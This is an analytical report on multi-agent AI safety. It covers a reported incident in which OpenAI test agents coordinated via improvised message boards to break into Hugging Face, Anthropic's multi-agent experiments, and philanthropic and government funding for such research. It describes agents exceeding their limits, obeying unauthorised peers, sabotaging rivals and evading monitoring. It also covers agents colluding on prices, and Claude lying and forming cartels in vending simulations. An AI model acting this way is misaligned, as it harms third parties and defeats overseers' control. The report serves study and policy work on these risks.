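The group was fairly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own test results, because the others would learn something. The investigators think the group achieved several things that no single agent of similar ability could have managed, even with a very long time.

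Agents also talked each other out of their doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It had no authority to do so, but the first agent treated the message as permission and continued. A small minority of other agents recognised the activity as unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated quickly joined in.

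The investigators had to read more than a thousand very long transcripts in a few days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did are less certain.

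### Why tests of single agents miss group behaviour

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published on the same day as the two reports, Anderson argues that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. He gives the example of an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude models. The hackers split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate agents. Checking whether each agent refused harmful requests would have found nothing wrong, because no agent received a request that looked harmful.

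Testers can also miss a rare behavior because they watch far fewer agents than a company launches. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for other agents if it got stuck. A tester who watches 500 agents one at a time has a 95% chance of never seeing a note. But if a company launches 20,000 such agents, and each acts independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one leaves a note. What happens next depends on how the other agents respond, and the tester has learned nothing about that because no agent in the test found a note.

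Anderson warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies in that situation are likely to go wrong too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a harmless example of copies behaving alike, from an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch of the project, and 18 chose the same one.

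Another of Anthropic's experiments shows more directly how a group can fail when its members would succeed. The researchers asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. With every model, a single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so a test of single agents would have missed these failures.

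The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for Anderson's argument, as he partly acknowledges. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so a good test for cheating by single agents would have given some warning. Anderson also wrote before OpenAI's full account appeared, and he knew of no agent that had tried to stop the group. Some agents did refuse or interfere, which suggests that peer influence was strong but not irresistible.

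### A lapse, or too little research?

Much of the evidence points to a lapse. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The company used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents taking the same test were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

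OpenAI's staff also had several warnings. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The on-call staff linked it to agents using a message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. When agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI wiped the board while repairing the damaged system, but the people in charge did not understand what the board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Fixing these mistakes required no new research. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises companies on security, treated the affair as a failure to respond to warnings.

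But the agents' behaviour began before this badly run test and was more widespread. They had been leaving each other notes during training since 12 May. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, because teams finish large jobs faster, and it believes the habit of improvising other channels grew out of this training. It discovered only after the incident, from the records of one training run, that serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have shared, had risen sharply as training went on. This fits Critch's 2020 forecast that companies would pay for research on fleets of cooperating machines without making the research "civic-minded".

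Another company's model has behaved similarly. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. He considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. Nobody has established that the two cases had the same cause, but carelessness at one company cannot explain both.

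The lapses explain how the agents got as far as Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them abandoned their separate tasks to help each other. OpenAI evidently understood that tendency poorly before July, and in that sense had done too little research. But the incident badly disrupted its own work. It stopped all work with the research model, interrupted reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next, and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI therefore had a strong private reason to prevent such an incident, even though part of the damage fell on Hugging Face. It seems to have misjudged a risk to itself rather than ignored a risk to others.

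Nearly all the evidence for both readings comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned remedies would help. So no outsider has confirmed the claim about the monitoring software or the explanation about team training, the strongest evidence for each reading. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover such causes.

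### Rules and reports for one model at a time

Company procedures make it easy to overlook groups of agents. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and a system card is its published report on a particular model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, says that risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". The company checks the results against thresholds in its framework. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them.

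The danger at Hugging Face depended on how many agents OpenAI ran at once, how long it let them work and whether they could reach each other. A threshold based only on what a model can do leaves out these factors, so it treats one agent the same as 20,000. Such a threshold is sensible for a model that might give away a dangerous recipe, since the recipe is as dangerous from one copy as from a thousand.

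Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models and the protections around them, so they are a better place to assess groups of agents. Anderson found the August 2026 edition generally thoughtful, but he thinks it underestimates the chance that many copies of a model will fail together. OpenAI's first new rule after the incident still depends on how capable the individual model is. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The rule would not cover a thousand weaker agents sharing a workspace, although OpenAI aims to monitor every task in which a model uses tools.

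System cards include somewhat more multi-agent testing than Anderson claims. He writes that, apart from some basic tests of multi-agent ability in the card for Opus 5, the only multi-agent test in any of them is Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. But the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) included a search test in which Opus directed a team of other Claude models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a team score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and R&D World (2026) lists team scores for two later models, taken from the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

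| Model | BrowseComp score, one agent | BrowseComp score, team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |

Anderson's broader point still holds, because these tests measure how much better a team does its job. That helps a customer decide whether to pay for several agents, but it doesn't show whether the team would lie, collude or abandon its task. Anthropic put the multi-agent section of the Opus 5 card, which has search and programming tests, in the chapter on capabilities. The chapter on alignment has sections on honesty, misuse and evading safeguards, but none on groups of agents.

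Anthropic responded to the summer's events in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. An incident involving groups of agents can therefore change how a company judges its models, even if it still judges them one release at a time.

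### What companies now do themselves

Anthropic published its multi-agent experiments on 13 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in but before the full reports. The experiments go well beyond the tests in its system cards, and some are about getting more useful work out of a team. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 free software projects for security flaws. Agents running Mythos Preview, an earlier model, found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write. Agents that worked separately found 21 in 6.5 million tokens. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could search everywhere, and about half its finds lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods did about equally well. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a customer might want to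 pay for both.

To test for conflict, the researchers gave three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one program, but told each to use a different programming language and did not mention the others. They had seen something similar happen in real use. All the models tested soon took the other agents for saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return, for instance by locking their accounts or shutting down their work. In 120 runs with each model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Greater ability did not guarantee good behaviour, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

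The pricing experiment is the most relevant to the critics' argument. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each was instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

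The incentive argument implies that companies will do little work on collusion, but Anthropic ran this experiment and published an unflattering result, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument. A short demonstration takes few resources, though, and Anthropic offers no remedy for the price-fixing. It calls for new environments and institutions for agents, and describes designing them as an open problem. All the agents were also Claude models, so the results don't show how a Claude agent would behave with a competitor's. They may also overstate how easily sellers would collude, because Anthropic expects agents in real markets to behave less alike.

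OpenAI's research after the incident is closer to its own immediate needs. The company concluded that its agents were poor judges of whom to work with, and it is building training exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from anyone without authority. Other exercises reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken instead of looking for a way round it. OpenAI also plans more tests of how its agents interact. Under its new incident procedure, staff must escalate certain signs, including unauthorised coordination between agents. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of work in progress, and it has not yet published results showing that the new training makes agents harder to recruit.

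### One company's fleet and other people's agents

All the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so this is a single-principal case even though the victim was another company. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on agents "under singular governance", and the break-in shows why the distinction matters financially.

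The attack was traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. That day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI system. This left no doubt that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI bore the embarrassment, the delays and the cost of repairs, so it had a strong reason to pay for research that would prevent another such attack. An outside funder who paid for monitoring OpenAI's test agents would mostly be saving OpenAI money.

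Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the attack by matching messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, which they could do because OpenAI held all the transcripts. If one company's agent had found the passwords, another's had worked out how to use them and a third's had given the order to go ahead, investigators would have needed private records from all three competitors. Blame would have been hard to assign, so each company would have had less reason to pay for prevention.

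Research on a company's own fleet partly helps with this problem. An agent that has learned to distrust unauthorised instructions should also be harder for a stranger's agent to recruit, and if OpenAI publishes the method, other developers can use it. But protecting an agent's owner does not always protect everyone else. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, did not need instructions from each other to keep prices high.

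Training an agent to look after its owner's interests can even make it treat others worse. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, and that Anthropic blamed business training combined with training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, but it may have returned in the next Opus model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record in a vending-machine simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. A simulation is weak evidence of how an agent would run a real shop. But a customer who wants a profitable agent would see a record score, and the suppliers and shoppers who deal with that agent don't pay the developer.

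## The $10 million multi-agent safety fund of 2026

On 11 June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, five organisations offered researchers up to $10 million to study how agents with different owners behave together. Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer among them. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the other four as the Cooperative AI Foundation; Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

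This call appears to be evidence against the claim that companies have little reason to pay for multi-principal research. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the money comes from Google, which the partners have not published. They consider applications jointly, but the Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that a "specific party or parties" will fund each project and may add conditions, so Google DeepMind could be funding half the projects or only two. The $10 million is also a maximum, and Schmidt Sciences funds long projects one year at a time without guaranteeing renewal.

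Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners promised decisions in the autumn. As of October 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog, so the terms of the call are the main evidence of what the money will fund.

### What the partners will pay for

Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or focused investigation, or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious project, with one or two years to do the work. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could join a project but not lead one.

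The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners set out four areas of research, and they put testbeds first because they think progress in the other three is hard to measure without them. They want simulated settings in which many agents, built on frontier models, interact over long periods using realistic tools, memories and budgets. For example, a research team might build a marketplace with several hundred buying and selling agents, where other teams could test their methods for catching price-fixing.

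The second area is the science of agent networks, including how a group's abilities change as it grows, how failures spread, and whether a group can divide up a forbidden task without triggering any agent's safety filter, as the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case did deliberately. The third is stress-testing the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make binding promises. The partners prefer to strengthen existing systems because a protocol is hard to replace once everyone uses it. The fourth is oversight, which includes detecting secret coordination, tracing failures to particular agents, and using "circuit breakers" to slow or halt an unstable network.

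The fund's exclusions closely follow the economic argument. The partners won't pay for research on the safety of single agents, for commercial products, or for work that mainly makes agents better at teamwork. They also exclude solutions that need one overseer with control of all the agents. Most of what OpenAI did after the break-in, such as monitoring its own agents' reasoning, probably would not have qualified. That seems right, since OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pay for that work.

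The research on tracing failures could have the largest indirect effect. A method that worked across several owners' agents would make liability easier to enforce, which could lead companies to spend far more on safety than the grant cost. But developers and platforms would have to adopt the method first, and a research grant can't make them. The partners also won't fund lobbying or research that advocates particular legislation, so someone else would have to pay for work to get the method adopted.

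### A general intelligence made of many agents

One of the papers that inspired the call is Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev, Simon Osindero and three other researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The researchers argue that AGI might first appear in a network of narrower systems that pass work to each other, rather than in a single model. They call this "Patchwork AGI".

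An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), gives their two reasons. Specialised agents can split up a hard problem, exchange results and check each other's errors, which lets them solve problems that none could solve alone. It may also be cheaper to use a modest specialist for each task than to run one very capable model for everything. The second reason makes the scenario more plausible, because a collective intelligence could emerge without anyone setting out to build one, as long as customers kept choosing the cheaper option.

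If general intelligence arose this way, testing models one at a time could miss it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents might gather resources, form lasting groups or get around restrictions together. An error in a database that many agents share could affect all of them at once. When one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for the result.

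They propose three layers of defence. The first is detection, which means monitoring the connections between agents, their use of computing power and any sudden jump in what they can do together. The second is containment, through automatic stops and networks divided into isolated segments. The third is legal and economic responsibility, which means establishing whether the model's developer, the operator, the agent's owner or whoever brought the agents together must answer for the harm. All three depend on giving each agent a lasting cryptographic identifier tied to an owner and keeping records of its important actions.

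The researchers acknowledge that the infrastructure does not exist on the necessary scale, that people can copy or forge identifiers, and that watching every interaction may cost too much. They also acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth of a general intelligence, and that AGI may arrive as one model. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents, but all three hold posts at Google, so their essay is not independent support.

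The case for the fund doesn't depend on this scenario. In MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and James Fox of Schmidt Sciences talked mostly about familiar problems on a larger scale, such as scams and cyberattacks. They also mentioned prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an agent will read. Asked about widespread economic collapse, Shah said he did not expect it by the end of the year.

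These are odd examples for a philanthropic fund. Security firms already sell protection against scams and intrusions, and the call excludes work on defending individual agents against prompt injection, though it accepts research on how attacks spread between agents. Price-fixing by sellers' agents would have been a better example, because nobody has an obvious product to sell against it. Refael Angel, co-founder of the security firm Akeyless, welcomed the money but warned that safety researchers can neglect dull, existing problems for exotic ones that may never arise. His warning is reasonable, though he has a commercial interest in the existing problems.

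### Why pay outsiders instead of hiring?

Shah, who questioned parts of Critch's forecast in 2020, now directs Google DeepMind's research on AGI safety and alignment. He gave MIT Technology Review two reasons why the company would fund outside researchers instead of hiring more of its own. Academics can look further ahead and do work that "isn't top of mind at industry labs", and multi-agent safety is barely a field yet, which he would like to change.

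Shah's first reason fits the specialisation and incentive explanations equally well, because what is top of mind at a company depends partly on what earns money. The second is easier to connect with a private return. A company that expects to need specialists in a few years gains if universities start training them now, even though its rivals can hire them too.

Outside funding also changes the four things that reduce a company's return on safety work, improving some and worsening others. It reduces free-riding because others share the cost. In the invented example, a $10 million testbed was worth $8 million to each developer. If a foundation and a government agency together contributed $3 million, a single developer could pay the remaining $7 million and come out ahead. Public and charitable money can therefore lead companies to spend money they otherwise wouldn't. It can also replace money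 a company would have spent anyway, and one can't tell which happened here without knowing who paid what.

Google may also have more at stake than most developers. Other companies' agents will use its search engine, advertising market, email service and cloud business. If swarms of agents damage these services, Google loses a good deal even when none of the agents is its own. Google has not given this as its motive, and it is an inference from the company's business, but it would explain why Google is the developer in this partnership rather than Anthropic or OpenAI.

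The legal obstacles are smaller for a university, which can buy access to publicly available models from several companies and test them against each other without any agreement between the companies and without any company seeing another's secrets. This doesn't work for unreleased models.

Google's exposure to blame is also limited, because researchers can learn a good deal from simulations without seeing its internal records. The published terms offer money but do not promise access to company logs or unreleased models, so the call leaves out the work that only companies can do. Still, a grantee could publish an unflattering comparison of Google's agents with a competitor's. Researchers normally keep their intellectual property, so Google does not seem to be buying a private head start.

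Traceable harm is the hardest part of the call to explain by self-interest, because better tools for attribution would make it easier to sue Google when its agents cause damage. Google might still want these tools if it expects other companies' agents to do most of the damage, or if it thinks regulators will demand them anyway. Or the people who run its safety research may think the work is worth doing, and the sum is small enough for a large company to let them fund it.

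Funding outside research does not by itself show that a company sees little profit in the subject. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, although alignment is the safety research with the clearest commercial value. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". Shah makes much the same argument for academia. OpenAI's gift was three-quarters of the maximum that all five partners together have offered for multi-agent work.

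### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The call draws on a small field that philanthropists had supported for about five years. The field started with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, and made its first grants in 2021.

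The foundation prefers to fund improvements that would be unlikely without its support. It also tries to avoid research that helps agents do harm. Understanding others well can help an agent deceive them as well as cooperate with them, and the ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding threats.

The foundation's funding is independent of the companies, but its people are less so. Of its six trustees, Dafoe and Thore Graepel work at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz is chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Its seven advisers include three people with posts at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. These insiders are well placed to judge what the companies will do without help, which the foundation needs to know. They might also steer money away from research that would embarrass their employers. There is no sign that they have, and the foundation has published pointed criticism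 of developers, including Hammond and colleagues' complaint that companies test their systems in isolation.

By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 research grants totaling roughly $3.1 million. The two largest, of $500,000 each, went to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory on the game theory of cooperation between advanced agents, and to Stanford University for a study of how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering another. A grant of £166,370 helped start a laboratory at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a grant of $134,175 paid for a contest, based on DeepMind's Melting Pot, that drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

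In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed a further grant of $150,974 to New York University and mentioned four other grants whose details it had not yet published. But even if the true total is now twice the 2024 figure, the new call could pay out more in one round than the foundation had given to research in its first five years.

The grants went to a fairly small, closely connected group. Three of the foundation's seven advisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, also led projects it funded. This is hard to avoid when few people work on a subject, but the foundation's judgement of what matters has had little competition. The group also overlaps with the companies, which supports Shah's hope of building a field. In 2023 the foundation, a charity, gave £10,000 towards the training of Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London who later became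 a researcher at Anthropic.

Much of this earlier work would have trouble qualifying under the 2026 call. Several of the grants supported theory or experiments with agents that learn by playing fairly simple games. The partners now reject such settings unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to frontier agents with tools and lasting memories. Some grants addressed related questions. A $233,264 project at Harvard University, for example, studied how one system should combine the preferences of many people. The field has produced many ideas about cooperation in general but has less experience with the expensive, realistic experiments the partners want.

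### Fewer living costs for students

The call offers larger sums to established teams, but the foundation has cut back its support for doctoral students. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, fellows starting in 2027 will not receive tuition funding or a living stipend. Each will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants and travel to some events.

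The cut affects few people. In the previous round, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 14 of 240 applicants won fellowships. Only those ranked in the top 1%, which would be two or three people, received money for living costs, up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. The other fellows got research and wellbeing budgets, as all fellows will in 2027.

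But those two or three awards could determine whether someone enters the field. A student with a funded place can use $7,600 to run more experiments, but one without a place can't live on it and will probably work on whatever subject a supervisor has money for. For a funder who wants a larger field, the student without a place is the better investment, provided universities aren't already willing to pay.

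The fellows' topics also vary in how closely they relate to multi-agent safety. One fellow planned to study the internal mechanisms that let agents coordinate covertly, and another to build a testbed with decoy agents that tempt others to collude. Several others work mainly on how AI can help groups of people deliberate or reach agreement. That work may be valuable, but the 2026 call explicitly excludes it, so counting every cooperative AI fellowship would overstate how many students work on multi-agent safety.

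### The fund that four companies pooled

The developers have also acted together. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million. The philanthropic donors included Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype.

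The fund is the kind of agreement that the invented testbed example allowed for. It shows that competing developers can share the cost of safety research at about this scale, and antitrust law evidently did not prevent it. But philanthropists contributed part of the money, and the Forum does not state each donor's share, so the fund doesn't show that the companies would have raised the full amount on their own.

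The Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation, and synthetic content such as faked images. Two of the 11 project titles mention multi-agent systems. One project, at the Institute for Decentralized AI, is about overseeing networks of agents, and the other, at the University of Toronto, is about how agents punish each other for breaking rules. If each received an average grant, the two projects got about $900,000 in total.

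Most of the other projects measure whether models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system, or whether an agent is scheming against its user. Developers need such tests for their own safety frameworks, so sharing them saves each developer some work. This is what one would expect from a club that puts its members' needs first, although weapons tests clearly benefit everyone else too. Still, two of the 11 projects are multi-agent, which is more than the paper counts would have suggested.

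The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over, so an association of developers now manages a fund meant to support independent tests of developers' models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which makes further grants for building up a new field less likely. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, administers the 2026 call, so the developer among the partners does not run the process.

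### How far the money goes

If every project received the maximum award for its tier, $10 million would fund ten large projects, 33 small ones, or a mix such as five large and 16 small. That is enough to start several research groups, and probably enough to build more than one serious testbed.

| Source of money | Sum | Projects | Multi-agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation, grants listed to December 2024 | About $3.1M | 12 | Most of it |
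| AI Safety Fund, the 11 grants above | More than $5M | 11 | 2 projects |
| The June 2026 call | Up to $10M | 10 to 33 at maximum awards | All of it |

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, offers separate funding for work on multi-agent security, and its *Request for Proposals* gives priority to practical systems that researchers can test in realistic settings. The table also leaves out Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Even a small share of its technical grants could add as much as the Cooperative AI Foundation has spent, so the sums in the table are a lower bound and do not establish that philanthropy as a whole neglects multi-agent safety.

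The call is small compared with both developers' budgets and other outside funding. MIT Technology Review describes the $10 million as "dwarfed" by the resources of Google DeepMind's own research teams. If one company researcher costs $1 million a year including computing power, a hypothetical figure, the whole call would pay for ten researchers for one year. By 2024, ARIA had put £59 million, roughly seven times as much as the call, into one branch of safety by design.

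Much of the funded research may also come too late. In June 2026, Shah thought agents would be numerous enough across the economy to make the risks a real concern in "a few more months", and he wanted to get ahead of that. Projects that begin in late 2026 and last one or two years will finish between late 2027 and late 2028. Some will publish early results, but a company that expected to need answers within months would have to do part of the research itself.

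More money might not help immediately. If Shah is right that there is hardly a field yet, there may be too few people who can run large, realistic experiments, and a $50 million fund would have trouble finding good projects. The 240 applications for 14 fellowships, and the hundred or more proposals for 11 AI Safety Fund grants, suggest that plenty of researchers want to do safety work, but they don't show how many proposals for multi-agent work deserved funding. The awards should help show whether money or researchers are in short supply. If the partners spend the full $10 million and turn away strong applicants, another funder could pay for the rejected projects immediately. If they spend much less because too few proposals were good enough, stipends for doctoral students would probably do more than a second call for proposals.

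## British public money for alignment and for trust between agents

Two British public bodies run research programmes several times the size of the June 2026 multi-agent call. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, leads a fund for alignment research. ARIA, one of the partners in the June call, runs its own programme on agents that must deal with parties they don't know. If the incentive argument is right, public money does the most good on work that companies have little reason to fund. By that standard ARIA chose the better subject, but AISI has specialist staff and access to unreleased models, which a grant-maker lacks.

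### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent around $12 million (about £9 million) on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

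New partners later took the total past £27 million. On 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million in its release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. DSIT gave no figure for Microsoft, the other partners or the British government. The fund announced its first 60 grants the same day, to projects in 8 countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project* from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Dividing the total by 60 gives an average of about £450,000. Recipients can also get cloud computing and regular advice from an AISI researcher.

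The fund received more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI judged them on criteria including relevance, feasibility and originality, and shortlisted 101, or about one in eight. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About 60% of the shortlist won grants.

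The fund's direction is guided by a board of outside experts that includes Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. AISI describes the advisers as guiding the research focus rather than choosing the winners, so this grant is not evidence of favouritism. But the Cooperative AI Foundation has the same overlap between advisers and grantees.

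### What the alignment money buys

One way to sort the projects is by the harm the researchers hope to prevent. A project counts as alignment if the harm would come from a single misaligned system, and as multi-agent safety if it would come from several systems interacting. Work on tracing harm counts as accountability, and work on protecting people regardless of which system is at fault counts as defence.

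AISI's announcement describes three projects to illustrate the fund's range, and two are clearly alignment projects. LawZero is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and both belong to a single system with one developer. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training with today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method is designed to follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers could calculate in advance how likely a given kind of result is.

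The third project is harder to classify. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI. Part of the project is alignment and control research on what happens when designers choose what an AI system remembers. For instance, a system that forgot each previous trial might be unable to tell whether it was in a test. Another part is about designing institutions around AI systems already in use, which could easily include dealings between agents with different owners.

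The fund's scope points strongly towards alignment. It is a better guide to the 60 grants than the three examples the funder picked, which can't support percentages for the whole set. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A study of whether copies of a model cover for each other would fit the first area. A public register of agents or repairs to free software would fit neither.

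The first question, the problem of control, takes the fund beyond the subjects companies favoured most. Delaney and colleagues counted no company papers on either control or multi-agent safety, and the fund leaves multi-agent safety mostly to others.

DSIT said in February that a second round would open in the summer. It did not open, and the AI Security Institute now says on the fund's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but a lack of demand is an unlikely explanation, since the first round turned away more than 700 applicants.

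### Smaller grants for systemic safety

Before the Alignment Project, AISI had a scheme much closer to what the critics want, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Systemic safety is about the settings in which people use AI, such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. For example, if several banks adopt trading agents built on the same model, the agents might all sell at the first sign of trouble. The market could then fall sharply even if each agent is doing what its bank asked. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the first objective as studying how AI interacts with its social, economic and technical surroundings.

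The scheme funded 20 projects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports grants of up to £200,000 each and a total of about £4 million. The total may be somewhat lower, since it would reach £4 million only if every project received the maximum. Cummings also reports that AISI planned further rounds with larger awards. According to AISI's page, applications have closed and the 20 projects are under way. It is too early to judge their findings.

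AISI's next scheme, the Challenge Fund of March 2025, was broader. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* puts it at £5 million, again with up to £200,000 per project. Its four areas, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, and only the last clearly continues the systemic work. The rules asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is the right test for a public funder. But AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, and a small charity, unlike a university, may not be able to cover salaries while it waits.

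### Does developers' money widen the programme or steer it?

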